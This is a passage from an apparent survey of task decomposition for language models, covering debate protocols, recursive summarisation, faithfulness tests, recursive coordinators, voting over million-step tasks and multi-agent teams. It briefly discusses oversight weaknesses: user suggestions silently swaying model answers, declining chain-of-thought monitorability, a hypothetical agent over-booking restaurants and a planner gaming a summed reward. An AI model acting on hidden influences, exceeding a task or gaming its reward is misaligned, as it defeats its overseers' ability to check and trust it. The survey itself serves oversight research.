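*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with a simpler rule. Alice splits her claim and says which sub-claims are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes among them. If it is too sensitive, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one sub-claim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues from there until a person judges the last claim.

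For example, suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and points to 66 that she says do. If there is really no majority, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim by checking one at random. If Alice points to only 50 papers, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

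Here ρ is the fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to stability. If Alice's original answer is wrong, each debate catches her with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, so catching her once takes at most ρ^d debates on average. A tree that splits every claim into 99 parts, five levels deep, has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. The number of debates needed depends on how the answers combine. The figures below follow from Li and colleagues' formula, assuming every level combines answers in the same way.

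| How the sub-claims support the conclusion | False sub-claims needed to overturn it | ρ | Average debates needed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 must be true | 1 | 99 | 9.5 billion |
| A majority must be true, and Alice says 50 are | 1 | 50 | 312.5 million |
| A majority must be true, and Alice says 66 are | 17 | 3.9 | 882 |
| A majority must be true, and Alice says all 99 are | 50 | 1.98 | 30 |

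In the first row, debate takes no less work than checking every claim. This is a serious restriction because many decompositions people have tried are of this type. A multiplication is wrong if any partial product is wrong, a mathematical proof fails if any step fails, and in Ought's movie-review experiment a claim was rejected if judges rejected any step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software that can check formal proofs for mathematical sub-claims, and debate where many pieces of uncertain evidence support a conclusion.

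The newer protocol is also safer in theory, because honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and this guarantee applies to every individual question. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask a person questions but has no information about how they reach their answers. Any such protocol needs a number of judgements roughly proportional to ρ^d, even with an honest Bob who can see the entire tree. (The proof assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different.) Better debate rules therefore can't remove the exponential growth, but they can make the base smaller by rewarding arguments that don't depend on any single piece.

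*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that a judge may need to inspect only a tiny part of a debate, because the number of bits the judge reads grows as the logarithm of the size of the question. This result is about the judge's reading, and it doesn't make an obfuscated error easier for the debaters to find.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who have to learn from verdicts how the judge decides. In some of their examples, debaters learn to answer correctly after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate, but never learn to if they oppose each other. They also show that a few wrong verdicts can have a disproportionate effect. For any multiple, however large, there are problems on which the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to that multiple of the number of wrong verdicts.

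Li and colleagues' proofs assume that the judge answers each final question correctly, but in practice wrong verdicts are common. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 per cent to only 57.6 per cent.

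## Language models as the workers

By 2021, researchers could give some of the small tasks to GPT-3 instead of to people, and later models also began to decide how to split the questions. This removed some obstacles that had held up the experiments with people, since models don't need scheduling and thousands of copies can work at once. Researchers could also give the same questions to a single worker and to a tree, and measure separately whether the tree's answers were better and whether they were easier to check.

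### Arithmetic with GPT-3

EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers, started with arithmetic, which GPT-3 was bad at. One task was to work out nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. They first gave GPT-3 ten examples, either with only the answers or with every intermediate line as well. When the examples included intermediate lines, GPT-3 wrote them in its own solutions too. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

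| Levels of nesting | Answering directly | Directly, with padding | Writing out the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4 | 13.9 | 66.4 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 39.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 17.2 |

The padding was a run of spaces before the answer, long enough to give GPT-3 as much computation as writing out the steps did. The padding didn't help, so the gain came from having the intermediate results written down.

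A single call wrote all the steps, so this test involved no isolated workers. A second test did. It defined a function h in terms of two values of g, and g in terms of two values of f. One call listed the values needed, other calls found them, and another combined them. GPT-3 got 22 per cent right with one level of functions, 5.7 per cent with two and 0.9 per cent with three, compared with 2.8, 0.6 and 0 per cent when it answered directly. If it gets each of two values right 22 per cent of the time, independently, it gets both right about 5 per cent of the time, which is close to what happened. (The example prompt that EleutherAI published for this task also contains wrong sums, such as 35 + 38 = 76, which can't have helped.)

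On a set of word problems with five possible answers each, GPT-3 never did much better than the 20 per cent you would get by guessing, with or without worked examples. Splitting a problem doesn't help if the worker can't do the steps, and many of these steps relied on facts, such as distance being speed multiplied by time, that the worked solutions often left unstated.

### Summaries of books the judges hadn't read

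In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried something close to Ought's example of summarising a book that no worker reads in full. A simple program cut novels, which averaged more than 100,000 words, into passages. GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, summarised each passage. It then summarised the summaries, usually 10 to 13 at once, until one summary covered the whole book. Each worker also saw as many of the preceding summaries as would fit, so the workers weren't fully isolated.

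People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two it had produced. They compared each summary only with the text it was meant to shorten, which might be a passage or a set of lower-level summaries. Collecting the same data from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020, none of which GPT-3 had seen in training, and had two people read each book and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15 per cent scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than those written by people. They also scored much lower than the model's work on any of the separate tasks, because errors from every level ended up in the final summary. Judges who saw only one step at a time would therefore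 have overrated the summary of the whole book.

Many of the errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the worker saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Another model, trained only to imitate people's summaries, mentioned a woman called Laura with breast cancer in its summary of Barack Obama's memoir, without explaining her connection to his presidency. Wu and colleagues also worried that the method could miss small signs of love or resentment that run through a whole book, because none is important enough to appear in a chapter summary.

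Training on the upper levels of the tree didn't solve this. A model trained only on the opening passages and the first summary above them did about as well as one trained on the full tree.

Much of the original reason for splitting books no longer applies. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, can read 272,000 tokens at once, enough for most novels. But people still can't read every book they want a model to summarise, and a tree of summaries lets them trace a doubtful statement back to the passage it came from.

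### Finding the placebo

Ought returned to decomposition in its research assistant, Elicit, this time using language models. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how programmers can improve a decomposition by trial and error. They start with a simple one, run it on questions with known answers, look through the recorded steps to find the one that failed, and fix that step or split it further.

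One task was to find out whether a medical trial had used a placebo, and if so, what it was. Elicit's existing method picked the most relevant paragraph of the paper and had OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 answer from that. It wrongly classified 14 trials, and in every case it had missed the paragraph that stated most clearly that there was a placebo. The programmers then added two ways of answering. The first copied their own reasoning by listing the groups in the trial, describing each one, and asking whether any looked like a placebo group. The second gave each paragraph to a separate worker, asked whether there was a placebo, and combined the replies.

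| Task | Questions in the test | Elicit's method | Best decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about papers on language processing | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Nearly all of the improvement on the first task came from asking about every paragraph. The version that copied the programmers' reasoning contributed almost nothing, because whenever it found a possible placebo group, it also concluded that participants might have known which group they were in. A short program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" got 94 per cent right, but described only 10 per cent of the placebos correctly.

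Splitting doesn't account for all of the gains on the last two tasks either. For the language-processing papers, a better way of selecting paragraphs raised accuracy from 38 to 55 per cent, and the rest of the gain came from adding worked examples to the prompt. Adding a step in which the model reviewed the paragraphs it had selected lowered accuracy on the question about participants from 61 to 54 per cent.

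Reppert and colleagues always knew the correct answers. Their results are good evidence that separate steps help a programmer find out what went wrong, but not that a supervisor who doesn't know the answer would notice that something had gone wrong.

### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Ought expected isolated workers to make reasoning more faithful. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a model related to Anthropic's Claude 1.3.

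Suppose a model is asked whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. Ordinary chain of thought uses a single call. A second method also uses one call, but the model writes sub-questions and answers them within it. The third method, factored decomposition, uses several calls. One call writes the sub-questions "When was the band The Shins formed?" and "When was the band Paramore formed?" Separate calls answer them without seeing the original question, and a final call receives the original question and both answers.

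Nobody can directly observe whether reasoning is faithful, so the researchers used indirect tests:

- They cut the reasoning short after each step and asked for the answer. If the model gives the same answer after reading little or none of its reasoning, the rest probably didn't matter.
- They had a model put a mistake into one step, continued the reasoning from there, and checked whether the final answer changed.
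- They added a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The written reasoning essentially never mentioned this suggestion, so any fall in accuracy means that something other than the stated reasoning affected the answer.

Each method answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four standard tests. Higher is better for the first two measures of faithfulness, and a smaller fall is better for the last.

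| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one call | Isolated sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Isolation made the reasoning more faithful but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points compared with chain of thought. It was still more accurate than giving the model examples and asking for an answer with no reasoning, which got 79.7 per cent right. Writing sub-questions without isolating them was not enough, since the model was most easily misled by the user's suggestion under that method.

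Both the gain and the loss come from giving each worker only its own sub-question. A worker given only "When was the band Paramore formed?" can't be influenced by what the user hopes to hear, but it also can't use helpful context. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question, and repeating them still produced no useful answer. Isolation didn't completely remove the user's influence, because the calls that wrote the sub-questions and the final answer both included the user's suggestion.

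In the test with inserted mistakes, a worker who knows that The Shins formed in 1996 might notice a wrong date and ignore it, which would make the answer more accurate but count as less faithful. So part of the higher faithfulness score may reflect a worse ability to correct errors, which is a drawback if the workers make many of them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought that training a model to decompose questions might improve both accuracy and faithfulness, but they tested only prompts.

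### How hard must a problem be?

If a single worker usually gets the answer right, splitting the problem mainly adds opportunities for error. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, looked for the point at which splitting starts to help. In their method, RDD, a model splits a problem, solves the pieces and merges the results. The model can also label the pieces so that the solution to one can use the answer to another.

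Suppose you want to replace each name in the list Lucy, Abdou, Olivier with its length plus one, and then reverse the list. The first sub-problem, P-1, produces 5, 6, 8. The second, P-2, is "Reverse the list: {P-1}." A scheduler waits for the first answer, inserts it into the second question and sends that question to another model call. The prompt for that call is "Reverse the list: 5, 6, 8", which doesn't show that the numbers came from names. Sub-problems that don't depend on one another can still run at the same time.

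The researchers tested RDD on Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. They compared it with running chain of thought several times, to use a similar amount of computation, and having the model pick the most consistent answer. When the task was to join one letter from each word in a list, RDD began to outperform chain of thought somewhere between 10 and 20 words. When the task was to replace words with their lengths and reverse the list, this happened between five and seven words. Chain of thought did better on shorter lists. When the prompt included examples of the letter-joining task, RDD began to do better on that task between 20 and 50 words.

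They also proved a simple condition. Let p be the chance of solving a problem directly, s the chance of splitting it correctly, and m the chance of merging correct sub-answers correctly. If every step has to succeed, splitting can improve accuracy only if

s × m > p.

This is necessary but not sufficient, because the workers also have to solve the pieces. Suppose p is 60 per cent and s and m are both 90 per cent, so s × m is 81 per cent. If there are five pieces and workers get each one right 95 per cent of the time, the tree succeeds about 63 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a direct attempt. If workers get each piece right only 90 per cent of the time, the tree succeeds about 48 per cent of the time, less often than a direct attempt.

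Merging the answers isn't always easy, either. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ofir Press and others, in which models that had answered every part of a question correctly still got the whole question wrong about 40 per cent of the time.

In practice, RDD can be more accurate than the formula predicts because the worker that merges the answers also sees the problem those answers are meant to solve. If a sub-answer looks wrong, the worker can ignore it and solve the problem directly. This improves accuracy, but a supervisor would want to rule it out because the answer no longer comes from the recorded steps.

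### Models that write their own decompositions

A programmer could solve either of the tasks in Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues' study with about one line of code. Current models can write that code themselves, and this has changed how they split problems.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long input as a variable in a Python session, outside the model's context window. The coordinating model starts with little more than the input's length and first few words. It writes code that searches the input, splits it and calls a model on the pieces. The code stores the results in other variables, which work much like Ought's pointers, except that a program can also loop over their contents. The coordinator receives only a shortened version of anything the code prints. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) limits this output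 to 20,000 characters for each block of code.

Without loops, a model has to write out every sub-task, so it can delegate only as many as it has room to write. A loop of a few lines can start a call for each of 10,000 entries. Code can also reduce the number of calls. For example, finding all pairs among 1,000 entries that meet some condition would take 499,500 calls if a model checked each pair separately. If the model labels each entry instead, that takes 1,000 calls, and ordinary code can then compare the labels.

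Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as a coordinator that called the smaller GPT-5-mini, and again with Alibaba's open model Qwen3-Coder. In the table, "code only" means the coordinator can write programs but can't call other models. With more than one level, the models it calls can also write programs and call other models. Scores are out of 100.

| Task | Coordinator | Reading the input directly | Code only | One level of calls | Three levels |
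|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about large programs | GPT-5 | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Research in 1,000 documents | GPT-5 | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Labelling entries and combining the labels | GPT-5 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Finding pairs of entries | GPT-5 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Questions about large programs | Qwen3-Coder | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 44.0 |
| Labelling entries and combining the labels | Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 32.0 |

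In the first two rows, most of the improvement came from keeping the input outside the model and searching it with code. The 1,000 documents were also far too long for GPT-5 to read directly. Calls to other models helped much more when the task needed a judgement about nearly every entry. Without them, Qwen3-Coder searched for keywords instead. GPT-5 scored almost nothing when it read the lists for finding pairs directly, even though they were only about 32,000 tokens long, well within its limit. So splitting can still help a strong model when the input fits easily.

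More levels weren't always better. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors in its programs, and when the models it called wrote programs, they made syntax errors too. The labelling test had only 50 questions and the pairs test only 20, so differences of a few points mean little.

Models can learn to decompose tasks better. Zhang and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 selected examples of Qwen3-Coder doing this kind of work. It improved by a median of 28 per cent on the four main tasks, although the examples came from other tasks. In another experiment, they rewarded a small model for correct answers on inputs of 64,000 tokens, and it also improved on inputs of a million.

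This partly serves as the manual that Ought's workers lacked. But rewarding only correct final answers brings back Ought's worry that the parts will lose their separate meanings.

### Compared with one long chain of thought

Reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering, already split problems within a single call. They have all the information at once, can go back to an earlier step, and don't need to explain the problem to another worker. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5.2 both alone and as a coordinator on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems whose parts depend on one another. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

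| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | With code and calls | With code, calls and hints on how to split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

When GPT-5.2 had to decide for itself how to split the problems, it solved far fewer in mathematics and computer science than it did with one chain of thought. With hints from the researchers, it solved more by splitting in every subject. So it still mattered who wrote the decomposition, even though the model had read many examples of people splitting problems.

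The largest gains, in logic and chess, may have little to do with delegation. A short program can keep track of a chess position perfectly, whereas a model working in words can lose track of a piece. The comparison doesn't include GPT-5.2 with code but without calls to other models, so it can't separate the effect of code from the effect of delegation. The test also favours splitting, because its problems were built out of sub-problems. The results are decent evidence that explicit splitting can still improve on a reasoning model, but weak evidence about questions that don't come with a ready-made structure.

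### Parts that a person can judge

If people can't judge a strong model's answers, one option is to train the model to split its work into parts they can judge. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* but haven't tested it. A strong model, the planner, splits each task. A weaker model, about as capable as a person and regularly retrained on people's feedback, solves the parts and scores the solutions. The planner combines the solutions, and a separate program checks whether the result is correct. The planner's reward is the correctness score plus the weaker model's scores for all the parts.

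Christiano's scheme relied on people to decompose tasks safely, whereas this one relies on good parts adding up to a good whole, which Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalisation. In their example, an AI agent has to book a restaurant for a group. It can ask each person where they want to eat, find a restaurant that everyone likes, and book a table. Each part is harmless, but an agent could also book a table at every restaurant anyone mentions and only then check which one they all like.

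They suggest restricting how the planner may combine the parts. In this example, a rule against putting one loop inside another would prevent the extra bookings. They also suggest keeping the parts about as hard as a person can handle, because if the parts are too simple, most of the reasoning moves into the combination, where the judge doesn't see it.

The proposed reward adds up the scores for the parts, so a planner could earn more by producing many easy parts, unless something limits their number. The method also needs a program that can check final answers, and no such program exists for long-term forecasts or government policy.

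*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how people judge tasks that a model has split for them. In the study, 416 people judged questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. In one version, Google's Gemini divided each question into sub-tasks and answered each sub-task several times. If its answers to a sub-task mostly agreed, the person saw the answer and could change it. Otherwise, the person had to answer the sub-task.

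Three people voted on each of 3,957 questions. Their accuracy rose from 62.5 per cent without help to 64.5 per cent with the split, but only because they agreed with Gemini more often when it was right. On the questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. They also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans, 84.9 per cent with the split compared with 89.7 per cent without help.

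A supervisor is most useful when the model is wrong, so this is a poor result for oversight. The likely reason is that people had little left to do. On one set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of the sub-tasks, and most people mainly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish what caused the difference. The comparison also doesn't test workers who see only their own piece, because each person saw the whole question and Gemini's suggestions. A fairer test of Ought's idea would hide the model's answers until people had given their own.

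### What a supervisor gains from splitting

The main alternative is to let a reasoning model work alone and read its chain of thought. This takes less compute and works well as long as the text reveals what the model is doing, but that kind of monitoring may be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well someone can detect bad behaviour by reading the model's reasoning. If that continues, there will be more reason to use isolated workers, because a worker that never sees the user's suggestion can't act on it, regardless of what its chain of thought shows.

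Isolation limits only what a worker is told about the task, and doesn't make the worker's reasoning visible. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the coordinator is itself a reasoning model. A supervisor can read its code and its messages to other models, but the decision to write that code may come from a long chain of thought with the same problems as any other. The final worker also has to be given the question, and as models get stronger, it can more often answer without relying on the sub-answers. The tests from 2023 could measure this, for instance by changing some sub-answers and checking whether the final answer changes, but Zhang and colleagues measured only accuracy and cost.

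Splitting has a clearer advantage when a task consists of many similar judgements. Suppose a tree labels 10,000 customer complaints by subject and counts them. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, someone who checks 100 at random has a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake, and can estimate how far off the counts might be. One long chain of thought about all the complaints has no separate pieces to sample. But if a single wrong label could change the conclusion, checking 100 at random would find it only 1 per cent of the time.

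## What decomposition costs with language models

Distillation was meant to spare people from running large trees, but language models are now cheap enough that researchers run some anyway. They can therefore measure four separate kinds of overhead: the number of calls, the text each call has to reread, the waiting time along the longest chain of calls, and the extra calls that catch mistakes.

Suppose you want to know which clauses in a contract expose a company to unlimited liability. The contract has 100 clauses of 500 tokens each, so one call can read the whole thing in 50,000 tokens. If each clause goes to a separate worker, every worker also needs the instructions and the contract's definitions, say another 1,500 tokens. (These figures are invented, and the table leaves out the calls that split the contract and merge the answers.)

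| Arrangement | Calls | Tokens read | Calls in the longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker reads everything | 1 | 50,000 | 1 |
| One worker per clause | 100 | 200,000 | 1 |
| Three workers per clause, to catch mistakes | 300 | 600,000 | 1 |
| One worker per clause, each waiting for the previous answer | 100 | a little over 200,000 | 100 |

Tripling the number of workers triples the bill but not the wait, because the workers can all run at once. In the last row, the bill hardly changes, but the work takes more than eight minutes at five seconds a call.

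Splitting a task can also reduce the number of tokens that models have to read. A model that works over many turns normally receives its whole history again at every turn. If each of 100 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or about five million. If 100 workers each need only 5,000 tokens, they read half a million in total. Providers often charge less for text they have just processed, which narrows the difference in price.

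### Long chains and voting

If a worker gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and mistakes are independent, a chain of 69 steps has about a 50 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. For a million steps, the chance is about 1 in 10⁴³⁶⁵.

Christiano's reliability amplification can prevent this. An efficient form of it is to keep asking new workers the same question until one answer leads by k votes. Suppose there are only two possible answers. Any series of votes that puts the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The winner has k more votes than the loser in both, and a right vote is 99 times as likely as a wrong one, so the first series is 99ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The chance that the wrong answer wins is therefore

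1 / (1 + 99ᵏ).

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision | Average calls per step | Chance of a million correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.04 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.06 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.08 | 99% |

Going from a lead of three to a lead of four takes one more call per step and nearly triples the chance of success. Each further vote of lead lets you complete a chain about 99 times as long with the same reliability. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) derive the general rule that, for a chain of s steps and a fixed chance of success, the required lead grows with the logarithm of s. The total number of calls therefore grows as s × ln s, much more slowly than a tree, which grows exponentially.

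Voting depends on workers being good at each step. If they are right 90 per cent of the time, a 98 per cent chance of completing a million steps successfully requires the winning answer at each step to lead by eight votes, which takes about ten calls per step. If they are right 60 per cent of the time, the lead must be 44 votes, which takes about 220 calls per step. When there are two possible answers and workers are right less than half the time, voting makes the results worse.

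Meyerson and colleagues also use the formula to argue for splitting a task into the smallest possible pieces. A worker that does 1,000 steps in one call, at 99 per cent accuracy per step, gets them all right about once in 23,000 attempts. Two workers will almost never give the same complete answer, so voting can't identify the correct one. In their model, the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call. But the model assumes that a worker never corrects its own mistakes and that votes compare whole answers rather than individual steps.

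The assumption that workers make errors independently is more serious, and you can't check it by looking at average accuracy. Suppose all workers always get the same 99 steps in every 100 right and give the same wrong answer to the other one. Their average accuracy is 99 per cent, but they vote unanimously for the wrong answer on that one step, so the chain fails within 100 steps no matter how many workers vote.

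A single step that workers usually get wrong can make the whole task fail. If workers choose the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one step of a million-step task, voting until one answer leads by four votes gets that step right only about 16 per cent of the time. Requiring a lead of ten reduces this to less than 2 per cent. Copies of one model that read the same prompt are likely to have some steps like this.

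### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues tested their method on the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier study, models that planned the whole solution themselves did well with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

Each worker saw the rules, the previous move, the current position and a short procedure. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the worker had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move of another disk. It replied with its move and the new position, which became the next worker's input. This was a relay, like Ought's programming game, except that the notes never grew beyond a list of 20 numbers.

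To choose a model, the researchers tried several on a random sample of steps and estimated the cost of a full run with each. Some small models made about as few mistakes as more advanced reasoning models. Among the commercial models, OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest error rate and gpt-4.1-nano had the cheapest tokens, but the researchers used gpt-4.1-mini because its expected total cost was by far the lowest. When its replies were short, it made a mistake roughly once in 1,000 steps. At that rate, a lead of two would give about a 35 per cent chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three about 99.9 per cent.

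They required a lead of three votes, which meant at least 3.1 million calls, and the run contained no mistakes. Nearly all of the cost came from the first three votes on each step.

The errors were not fully independent, though. In a trial, Meyerson and colleagues had run the model twice on the same 10,000 steps and found none that it got wrong both times. This was weak evidence of independence, because even independent errors at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would fall on the same step in only about one in 100 trials of that size, and a trial of 10,000 steps will probably miss a problem that affects one step in a million. In the full run, when they accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong much more often than independence predicts.

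The system discarded any reply that was over 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asked again. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 per cent of the time, often because the model had misread the position early on and then kept contradicting itself. The filtering hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which several workers failed together.

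One step still took 18 votes, though nobody had predicted that it would be hard. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg had disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. Some workers read the list from the wrong end, thought disk 14 was on top, and put disk 13 on it. Luckily, these workers wrote down the resulting position in two different ways, which split their votes between two candidates, while the correct votes all went to one. Extra samples taken afterwards increased the correct answer's lead, so it would probably have won even without the split.

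The researchers defined what counted as a step and supplied the method in the prompt, so the model did not have to work out how to split the puzzle. A short list fully describes the puzzle's current state, so a worker doesn't need to know the earlier steps. Each step has exactly one right answer, so a program can count votes by checking whether replies match. Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested execution, which is following a strategy, rather than insight, which is finding one. They also acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle.

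The experiment shows that small mistakes don't have to ruin a very long computation, which was one old worry about factored cognition. It doesn't address the other worry, how to find the right computation, and it doesn't reduce waiting time. Votes on one step can run in parallel, but each move depends on the one before, so at five seconds a step, a real relay of this length would take about two months.

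In a smaller experiment in the same paper, models chose the decomposition themselves. To multiply two numbers, one worker proposed two simpler sub-problems and a way to combine their answers, and other workers voted on the proposals. The process then repeated on the sub-problems, and workers also voted on the solutions. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95 per cent of the six-digit ones.

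That is a real improvement over asking the model directly, but it takes many more calls. Suppose every problem splits in two at each of five levels. Without voting, the tree takes 94 calls, with two for each of the 31 problems that split and one for each of the 32 that don't. If each decision instead needs five candidates and at least three votes, the total is at least 752. The model has also seen many good decompositions of multiplication problems.

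### Teams of agents

Other systems split a question into fewer, larger pieces and give each to an agent, a model that works in a loop, using tools such as web search and deciding what to do next. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 delegates to agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent. One question was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided it into separate tasks, while the single agent searched slowly, one search at a time, and never found the answer.

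The gain came at a much higher cost. Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, reports from Anthropic's post that agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. A team is therefore nearly four times as expensive as a single agent, if the price per token is the same. Anthropic also found that on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic thinks teams work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2 per cent gain therefore doesn't measure how much splitting adds for the same money.

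Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the two effects. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same maximum number of total turns. In an independent team, the agents never communicate and a final step just joins their outputs. A centralised team has a coordinator, a decentralised team has discussion among its members, and a hybrid team has both.

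| Task | Single agent's score | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Everyday office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
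| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Averaged over all six sets and all four kinds of team, the change was −0.3 per cent, so splitting gave no benefit on average in this study. The average hides a difference between tasks that divide into independent parts and tasks that don't. To analyse a company, one agent can read the news, another its official filings and a third can look into its operations, and none of them needs the others' results to start. In the Minecraft task, a single agent looks up a recipe, puts the materials on the grid and makes the object. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third did necessary work, and the agents also had to report to each other.

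Kim and colleagues put the overhead of coordination, relative to a single agent, at 58 per cent for independent teams, 263 per cent for decentralised ones, 285 per cent for centralised ones and 515 per cent for hybrids. Overheads this large were possible despite matched budgets because the researchers matched the maximum number of turns, which doesn't guarantee equal token use.

Running agents in parallel reduces waiting time but not the bill. In their accounting, a coordinator that directs n agents for r rounds, with k turns per agent in each round, needs about r × n × k calls, plus r for the coordinator. With three agents, two rounds, and five turns per agent in each round, the total is 32 calls, of which only about 12 have to happen one after another.

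Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. I would treat this threshold as a rough guide at best. In the table, a single agent is well above it on office tasks, yet the best team still did better. Command-line tasks are below it, but most of the expected benefit did not appear. The threshold comes from a statistical model that explains a little over a third of the variation in new data, and it depends on an estimated effect of team size that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

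The study also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the agents' transcripts. The share of tasks that teams got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, and error amplification no longer had a significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams. Independent teams did badly in most of the tests, but the 17.2 figure is a poor measure of how badly.

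Tokens per agent can be a misleading measure of how efficient a larger team is. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use as teams of agents built web applications. It found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total use kept rising as teams grew. For example, if four agents use 100,000 tokens each and eight use 80,000 each, the larger team uses fewer tokens per agent but 60 per cent more in total.

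### Models that can work for longer

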